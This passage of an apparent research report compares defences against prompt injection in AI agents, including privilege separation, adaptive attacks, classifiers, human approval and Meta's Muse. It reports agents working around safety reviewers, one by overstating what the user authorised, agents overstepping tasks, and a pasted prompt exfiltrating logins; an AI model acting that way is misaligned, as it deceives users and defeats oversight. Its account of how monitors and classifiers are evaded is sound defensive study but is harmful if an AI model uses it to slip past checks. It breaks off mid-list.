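CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, provided the baseline in 2025. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives the scores from CaMeL's own paper. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

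The loss was much larger than seven percentage points with a weaker model. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and it scored 30.9%, against 61.9% for the undefended agent. They allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual to save money, but that explains little of the gap, since they put its originally reported score at about 35%. The gap is probably so large because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, which a weaker model does badly.

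With GPT-5, Prudentia, the policy-aware agent built on FIDES, completed 72.7% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person anything, according to Kolluri and colleagues. FIDES itself completed 57.1%, and a simple agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 35.1%. When the agents could ask without limit, Prudentia completed 80.0% and the simple agent 72.3%. Prudentia needed about seven approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with 52 for the simple agent.

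These runs measured only usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues assume that no attack succeeds, because the policies block hostile actions and a person would refuse any that reached the approval stage. They tested attacks separately using WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. Injections diverted the simple agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks in about as many steps. But WASP's legitimate tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what a stranger wrote.

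Prudentia's extra planning makes it more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a simple agent with security labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) tested a much simpler design on the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. The design divides an email assistant into a reader, which sees the mail and can only store a summary, and an actor, which can send mail but sees only the summary. The attacks came from a public Microsoft challenge in which contestants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

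The contestants had made 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao filtered these and removed duplicates, which left 22,899 attacks to run against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini. The agent resisted 97.2% of them with no added defence. The other 649 succeeded, and Cheng and Tsao used them to test the separated versions.

| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
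| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

The structured messages had fixed fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items, which removed much of an attack's persuasive wording. With a single agent, they were least effective at protecting private data, and 28.3% of attempts to steal budget figures still succeeded, compared with none when there were two agents.

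Isolation clearly accounted for most of the protection, but the separation was not strict. The summary field still held free text, and Cheng and Tsao found that injected content got into 63.7% of the structured summaries. A simple pattern checker flagged suspicious summaries but let them all through so that the researchers could count the leaks. The actor therefore read text that an attacker had influenced, and it could still send mail. The attacks failed at that point because the model didn't act on the diluted instructions.

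The experiment also did not test how useful the pair of agents was. The assistant's job was to summarise mail and answer questions about it, so only the attacks gave it a reason to send any. Removing the sending tool would have produced the same result of zero. Cheng and Tsao did not measure how many legitimate requests the pair could handle or how much the second agent added to the cost.

### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

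The contestants wrote their attacks for a different assistant, before the reader and actor existed, and none tried to get an instruction through a summary. No attack succeeded, which shows that old attacks fail against the new design, but attackers who study the design will write different ones.

Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 649 independent attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.5%. Selecting attacks that had beaten the single agent once may also make the defences look more effective than they are. Models vary from run to run, so some of those attacks might have failed on a second try without any defence.

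AgentDojo's standard attack has a similar weakness, because its wording is widely known and newer models resist it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence added to that model will appear to work. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a fixed set of attacks would be unsatisfactory, and built AgentDojo so that others could add new ones.

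### Twin Agent's short hints

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) makes attacks harder by allowing the model that reads untrusted text to pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In the shopping test, this quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 for support and relevance, and the agent sees the median scores but never the reviews. No attack succeeded in the shopping, calendar or bug-fixing tests. A dishonest review can still influence a score, which the paper treats as outside its scope, and a developer has to design a new set of fields for every kind of task.

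Twin Agent, from July 2026, avoids that design work by allowing free text but keeping it very short. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, so it advises a Safe Agent, which acts without ever seeing untrusted content directly. At each step the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 characters in most tests and 200 on AgentDojo. A language-model detector checks each hint before it reaches the Safe Agent.

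Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on 232 software bugs, with attacks hidden in the bug reports. With GPT-5.2, the undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and no attacks succeeded. A strictly separated pair, in which nothing passed from reader to actor, also resisted every attack but fixed no bugs, because the actor had no information about them. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

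On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%, and overall task completion rose from 61.9% to 62.9%. Completion of the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other settings offset that drop.

Hu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the design. As they expected, the attacker took over the Explore Agent every time. It got the Safe Agent to carry out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). None of those 11 attacks worked again when each was rerun five times, so their initial success seems to have been partly chance. Longer hints made the agent more useful and easier to attack.

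Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their design relies on the observation that today's strongest models are hard to hijack with a very short message. But a false account number fits within 200 characters and can do harm without hijacking the actor. A personal agent built this way, with no fixed limits on its actions, would count as erosion, because only the judgements of two models would limit what a hostile hint can do.

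### A gate between the agent and the computer

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) separates an agent's decisions from their execution. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact file that the gate examined. The system blocked 61.3% of attempts to abuse an approval, for instance by altering the file afterwards. Adding a second check of the file just before it ran raised this to 90.3%.

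The September 2026 tests assume that an attacker already controls the agent, so they measure how much damage a hijacked agent can do. Of 117 dangerous commands written to slip past the rules, 98.3% got through when the agent ran them directly. A basic gate reduced this to 43.6%, the full set of roles to 30.8%, and an operating-system sandbox to 7.7%. Jing acknowledges that the sandbox was responsible for much of the improvement.

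The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing actually ran a set of the commands, 5 of the 66 that could test the sandbox (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five the model had predicted. In the only clear escape, the sandbox failed to stop a deletion on a different disk volume.

The security measures blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed the agent to write to fewer places than the gate did. Aligning the two sets of limits might let some of these tasks through. The gate uses no tokens and took 4 to 6 milliseconds when its log was empty. With 50,000 entries in the log, which Jing estimates an agent would reach within a month or two, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. A better search method reduced that to less than one millisecond.

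Jing also tried just telling three models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. In a smaller sample, they let through between 89.8% and 100% of the commands. Jing counted a request for approval as letting the command through, as if the agent could approve itself. This scoring is harsh on a cautious model but realistic if nobody is there to answer.

### Attackers who adjust

Two studies from June 2026 tested separated designs against attackers who change their approach. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* examined Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. The check is fixed code, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during the task, so an attacker can target that model.

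The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a sample of AgentDojo tasks and repeated the study three times. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at the model that writes the permissions succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the attack's gentler wording was also less persuasive to the agent itself, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

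In a broader test, Ma and colleagues ran ten defences on five main models against an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve and learned only whether each attempt had worked. With GPT-4o mini, the two kinds of defence performed differently. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, stopped every standard attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. Revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a planned course of action but uses a model to judge conflicting instructions, standard attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time and revised attacks 6.4%.

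CaMeL and ROPE, which both track where data came from, held up best. Rewording an attack doesn't change its origin, so it gives the attacker no advantage as long as the policies are right. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the agents' usefulness most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be worth having.

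So far, separation has withstood adaptive attacks much better than filters have. However, the attackers in these two studies made only a few attempts or used a single template, and none used the most powerful optimisation methods, which need access to a model's internal weights.

### Whether the price is falling

The table compares the main results. The pairs of figures show the agent without separation and then with it.

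| Design and source | Model | Tasks | Attack success | Tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original test, cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | o3 | AgentDojo, under attack | Not given → 0% | 84% → 77% | 2.7 to 2.8 times the tokens |
| CaMeL, Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% | Not given |
| Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues | GPT-5 | AgentDojo, approvals allowed | Assumed 0% | 72.3% → 80.0% | About 4 to 10 times the price, with GPT-4o |
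| Reader and actor, Cheng and Tsao | GPT-5 mini | Email questions and summaries | 100% → 0% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 232 software bugs | 97.0% → 0%; 4.7% if adaptive | 61.2% → 62.5% | About twice the price |
| Gate and sandbox, Jing | None; commands fixed in advance | Commands on one Windows computer | 98.3% → 7.7% | 100% → 88.9% | No tokens; milliseconds per check |
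| Progent, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Qwen2.5-7B | Part of AgentDojo, under attack | 25.8% → 4.2%; 2.6% if adaptive | 45.2% → 27.1% | About 15 times the model calls |

The number of tasks lost to separation on AgentDojo has fallen. CaMeL lost seven points with a strong model in 2025, while Prudentia with GPT-5 completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the simple agent did with unlimited approvals. Better models account for part of the improvement. Under the same policies, Prudentia's score without approvals rose from 59.1% with o3-mini to 72.7% with GPT-5.

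Computing use shows no such trend. Prudentia achieved its gains with more planning, and Twin Agent kept its computing use to about double partly by giving up the strict guarantee. No design has yet demonstrated separation, full usefulness and low running costs together.

Defenses again make agents less useful when tasks are harder. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of something it finds, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first. The researchers told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, as an unattended agent would have to. With GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 53.3% of the tasks, compared with 30.0% for DRIFT, 6.7% for Progent and none for CaMeL. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, because its fixed program could not handle the tasks. Neither Kolluri and colleagues nor Hu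 and colleagues tested their newer designs on AgentDyn.

### How far the tasks resemble months of work

An AgentDojo task takes about 3.5 steps on average and usually involves a single application. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the original 97 tasks require the agent to replan, which favours designs that plan every step in advance. Their own tasks average 7.1 steps across about three applications, and they say even these are far from real conditions.

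A personal agent also works from vaguer instructions. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. When the user told an undefended GPT-4o mini agent to do whatever a document said, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with at most 63.9% for more precise requests. The defenses Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. But Progent and DRIFT often did so by limiting the agent to read-only tools, which also prevented it from carrying out the user's instructions.

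Benchmarks report the chance that one attack succeeds, but a personal agent may receive hostile messages for as long as it runs. If each message independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The two attacks that beat the free-form reader and actor are 0.31% of the 649 strongest attacks and about 0.009% of all 22,899. With one hostile message a day, the first rate gives a 68% chance of a breach within a year, and the second gives 3%. Real attacks are not independent, and a message that works once will probably be sent again, so these figures only illustrate how much a small rate can matter.

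AgentDojo also resets its accounts between runs, so it cannot detect the delayed memory attacks that Xu, Wang and colleagues tested. Jing's longest run lasted 24 hours and measured the gate's speed and reliability under simulated work, but not whether an agent was still following its user's wishes at the end.

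## Tests of the substitutes: trained models, action classifiers and human approval

Separating an agent's parts takes more computing power, makes the agent less useful, or both, so companies have good reason to look for substitutes that stop injections equally well. They can train the model to ignore planted instructions, have an action classifier check what the model is about to do, or ask the user for approval. If any of these worked as well as separation, the rules would be unnecessary. All three have now been tested, though the companies that sell the agents ran or paid for most of the tests.

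### Models trained to resist injection

In 2025 there was little reason to trust a model's own resistance to attack. That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a test of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past all twelve, in most cases more than 90% of the time.

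Models have become much harder to hijack since then. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions, and rewards resistance only if the model can still do legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, puts Astra's resistance to instructions planted in third-party content at 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for this test, and a model may do better against an attacker it has trained with than against an unfamiliar one.

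OpenAI and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, also used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, which cover coding, tool use and operating a computer. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from arenas Gray Swan ran in the first half of 2026, so nobody had written them with Astra in mind.

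Anthropic's models have improved in a similar way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, puts the success rate against Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, and calls that model the company's most robust yet on the external IPI benchmark.

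The only figure for Google is old. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates as high as 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several newer Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, so the old result is a poor guide to Google's current agents.

Attack success rates depend heavily on where the agent is working. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface. Safeguards around the model reduced the graphical-interface success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them, and describes the browser results before safeguards as much worse.

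| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5% to 6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
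| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | – | 5.5% after 15 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | – | 2.0% after 15 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | – | 27.0% after 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | – | 8.5% after 15 | OpenAI |

Opus 4.8 looks far weaker than Opus 4.7 in this table, and in coding it looks weaker than Opus 4.6. Harder tests are a more likely explanation than such a large decline in the model. A figure such as 0.1% therefore applies to a model facing a particular set of attacks in a particular setting, and a company can't assume it will hold for a personal agent that reads mail and browses the web. The trend within a single test is better evidence, and there the attack success rate has fallen by more than half from one model to the next.

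### One attacker, many attempts

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.1% would compound over 100 attempts to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure for Opus 4.7 was lower, at 5% to 6%, even though the attacker was adapting. The gap was wider for Opus 4.5, where a 4.7% rate would compound to over 99% after 100 independent attempts, but the measured result was 63%.

The likely reason is that scenarios differ. A model may be immune to an attack in most of them and vulnerable in a few, so further attempts on the immune ones achieve nothing. For example, if one scenario in 16 has a success rate of 1.6% per attempt and the rest have zero, the average for one attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, it is 5%, close to what Anthropic reported.

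This is good for a user whose agent works in an immune scenario, but it also helps an attacker who can find out which scenarios are vulnerable. Such an attacker would concentrate on the weak scenario, where 100 attempts succeed about 80% of the time.

An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim might make one attempt on each of ten million users. At a 0.1% success rate, the expected number of successes is about 10,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attacker has practised on a private copy of the agent and sends only messages of the kind that work 1.6% of the time, the expected number is 160,000.

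A company sees traffic from all its users, so it can recognise a message that arrives in thousands of inboxes and block it after the first complaints. That limits how long an attacker can use one message, but it doesn't help people whose data has already been taken, and it works less well if the attacker rewrites the message for each recipient.

### How Claude Code's classifier works

Claude Code's auto mode adds a second model to the trained one. Anthropic published its main tests of the system in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a probe that checks the web pages, files and tool outputs the agent receives for attempts to hijack it, and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds one. When the agent proposes an action, the user's fixed permission rules apply first. Auto mode ignores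 any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would bypass the classifier.

The classifier then checks whether the action fits what the user wanted. It screens mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, the agent can find a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the agent can't make progress.

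Anthropic has given the classifier more information over time. It now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine for one destination and a leak for another. Its instructions also forbid it to approve exfiltration, even at the user's request, but this is not a fixed limit because a model still decides whether an action counts as exfiltration.

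OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a comparable feature called Auto-review. A second model evaluates certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, and it can block them.

Both arrangements rely on the agent accepting a refusal. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round an Auto-review refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round a refusal. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but they involved no attacker. A fixed network limit would have held whatever the agent tried.

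### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt, a request to confirm an action, changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and no dangerous command ran.

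Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

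By these counts, a human reviewer would add little to the classifier. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught 6. Some commands probably looked routine to both. Multiplying two safeguards' failure rates can therefore make the combination look safer than it is.

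Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

People would probably do better at work than they did in the study. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and they were paid to get through a task. The study also tested only one kind of prompt, a technical command among other technical commands. A person who sees "send your tax return to this unknown address?" once a month has an easier decision. Anthropic notes that users reject proposed plans far more often than individual commands, so people do pay attention to some requests.

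In a separate analysis of real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but its size is much less certain.

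### What the classifier misses

In May, Anthropic reported a higher estimate than the 11% miss rate in the tester study. Auto mode let through about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent oversteps its task with no attacker involved. It blocked only about 0.4% of harmless commands. The 17% came from 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It also came from an earlier version of the classifier.

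Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked and kept another set back. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Anthropic could not tune the classifier to attacks it had never seen, so the improvement seems real. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

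Some attacks contain nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, and here the request came from the user. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the login details out of the agent's reach.

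### The 720 injection attempts

Auto mode's best result came from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. Anthropic did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Each scenario was an attempt to use untrusted content to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

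Most of the resistance to attacks came from the models rather than the classifier. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160 runs. This left the classifier almost nothing to stop, so the test provides little evidence of how well it works.

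The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about what a second model can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. OpenAI has also replaced Sol with Astra, which resists injection better.

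If all 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the runs repeated 72 scenarios, so they weren't independent. If those scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, as many as 4% of such situations could be vulnerable without any of them appearing in the test.

The attackers had also optimised their messages against Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than auto mode, which made the test easier for the agents. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both companies' agents, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser products, which may have made the test harder. Three weeks after the results came out, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that an independent researcher had got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

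### When the agent decides whether to ask

A personal agent can also make most decisions itself and ask the user only about the important ones. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them in writing when to pause for approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces that it made deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. These tests measured mistakes rather than resistance to attack.

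With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%. Most of the benefit came from payments, where unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer Astra had harmful outcomes in 3.4% of runs without the policy and 3.0% with it. Its unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data exfiltration was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

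So asking for approval helped a careless model a great deal but a careful one much less. Data leaks may have persisted because the model didn't recognise them as leaks. A model can ask for approval only when it detects a disclosure, whereas a mail program can hold every message to an unknown recipient without checking whether it leaks data.

### "Defeating the lethal trifecta"

Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar drew a bold conclusion from the August results when he spoke of "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu had told him in July that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu also said that the risks of injection and exfiltration were far lower than with the average human reviewer.

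The claim about human reviewers is well supported, and Willison accepts it, having no faith in asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he has long held that even 99% is not good enough in security. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job.

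Anthropic's engineers were more cautious than Shihipar. In May Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and advised developers to contain the agent first and shape the model's behaviour second. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared auto mode with what people do when an approval prompt appears, and auto mode did far better. The separation rules are an alternative to both. A tester who approves 86% of dangerous commands is a poor baseline for judging whether an agent can safely hold all three capabilities, because an agent that cannot send data to strangers needs neither the tester nor the classifier to stop it.

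Better checking may also lead people to delegate more. In the tester study, people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If users respond by letting their agents attempt more than eight times as many dangerous actions, more will get through in total. Anthropic describes the same tension in its own products, where training and safeguards have made failures less likely but wider access has increased the damage a single failure could do.

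### When a low failure rate is good enough

A failure rate means little without the size of the loss. If an agent receives n hostile messages a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success costs the user L, the expected yearly loss is n × p × L.

If an agent receives 100 hostile messages a year and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the user should expect one successful attack every ten years. If the agent can spend at most $50 before someone has to approve more, the expected loss is $5 a year, which many people would happily pay for the convenience. If the attacker can empty an account holding $20,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year even though the model is just as resistant, and almost nobody should accept that.

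By a similar calculation, an attack is profitable if p × G exceeds c, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, G is the attacker's gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. If sending a message costs a tenth of a cent and one in a thousand works, a gain of just over $1 makes the campaign profitable. A low success rate therefore deters attackers only if attempts are expensive or there is little to steal. Limiting the losses also makes attacks less profitable by reducing G, whereas a better classifier reduces only p.

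Willison's standard is too strict for losses that are small and reversible. If a hijacked agent misfiles messages or deletes mail that the user can restore, an occasional failure is a nuisance. A company can reimburse mistaken purchases and spread the cost over all its users, as long as attacks don't succeed against too many of them at once.

His standard fits exfiltration much better. Once a stranger has a medical record or a private photograph, nobody can take it back, and a refund doesn't make it secret again. The loss is also hard to limit, because a single stolen message may contain a password reset link that opens another account.

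A cap has to hold even when the model and classifier have both failed, so neither can enforce it. The bank or payment service should enforce a spending limit, and deleted mail has to stay somewhere the agent cannot erase it. An agent also cannot leak a password it never receives. The argument for tolerating some successful injections therefore depends on fixed limits like those the separation rules require, though they can be narrower.

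For the email assistant, this would leave routine mail to the model and the classifier, but the user would still have to approve each attempt to send private files to an address they had never mentioned. These requests would be rare enough for the user to read, and they would be about a person and a document instead of a line of code.

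## What the personal agents now on sale keep apart

Fixed limits matter most where a loss is permanent, such as when private mail reaches a stranger. The personal agents now on sale have fixed limits, some of them elaborate. Most of these limits keep the agent away from the company's servers, other customers and the user's passwords. Fewer stop a stranger's message from causing the agent to send mail, which is the risk the separation rules address.

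A control can also be only partly fixed. Software can force everything an agent sends through a checkpoint that the agent cannot avoid or switch off, but the checkpoint may use a second model to check whether each message looks safe. An attacker cannot bypass this checkpoint but may be able to get a harmful message through by fooling the second model.

### Muse's computer and its cell

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*, Meta reportedly planned the product, under the name Hatch, as a consumer version of OpenClaw, which is too complicated for most people without technical skills. Users write to Muse in its own app or on WhatsApp. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it can send email, book travel, fill out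 forms and negotiate for its user. Muse also keeps working on a goal without further prompting.

With a mail account connected, Muse therefore has all three capabilities. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta tries to make this acceptable by assuming that the agent may be under attack through the data it reads and designing the surrounding system to limit the damage.

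Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's servers. It has a browser and enough power to compile code, run scheduled jobs and support several subagents at once. The user's files and the logins for connected services stay on this machine. Some data leaves it so that Meta can run the language model and collect technical measurements.

The agent works in an isolated cell on the machine, a Linux container with its own file system and network connection. Administrator rights inside the cell do not apply outside it. The operating system also blocks the cell from certain actions, such as changing the machine's network settings. Meta keeps the safety services and the more sensitive data outside the cell because it expects the cell to handle untrusted content.

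These limits hold whatever the model does, provided the software has no serious flaws. A hijacked agent should not be able to switch off the services that monitor it or read another customer's mail. But strangers' messages, the user's working files and the tools that act on them all share one isolated environment. The OpenClaw experiment by Cheng and Tsao separated the part that read mail from the part that could send it, while Meta keeps both in the same environment.

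### Passwords the agent never sees

Muse uses its customers' accounts without seeing their real credentials. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the agent works with surrogate tokens in place of passwords and payment details, which stay in encrypted vaults. A prompt injection that makes the agent print every credential it holds should therefore expose only the tokens, so the attacker can't take the user's password and log in from another computer later.

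Hiding passwords from the agent is a real and useful separation, but the agent can still act within the user's accounts. It can forward the user's Gmail without the password because it already has permission to send mail, so a prompt injection only has to change what it sends and to whom. Hiding passwords also does little to protect accounts that can be reset by email, since the agent can get into them by opening a reset message.

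### A stranger's email passes through Muse

Besides hiding credentials, Meta uses a service outside the cell to check the text that enters and leaves the main model. The service runs separate models and classifiers that look for injection attempts and other threats. Every interaction with the outside world then goes through the Sentinel, which Sheasha says the agent cannot override. Mathrubhumi describes the Sentinel as a second agent that monitors outgoing traffic and halts transfers, purchases and emails.

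Suppose a stranger writes to a Muse user, and the message tells the agent to forward private mail to an unfamiliar address. The attack has to get through these stages:

1. The mail connector brings the message into the cell.
2. The classifiers examine the text on its way to the model and may flag it.
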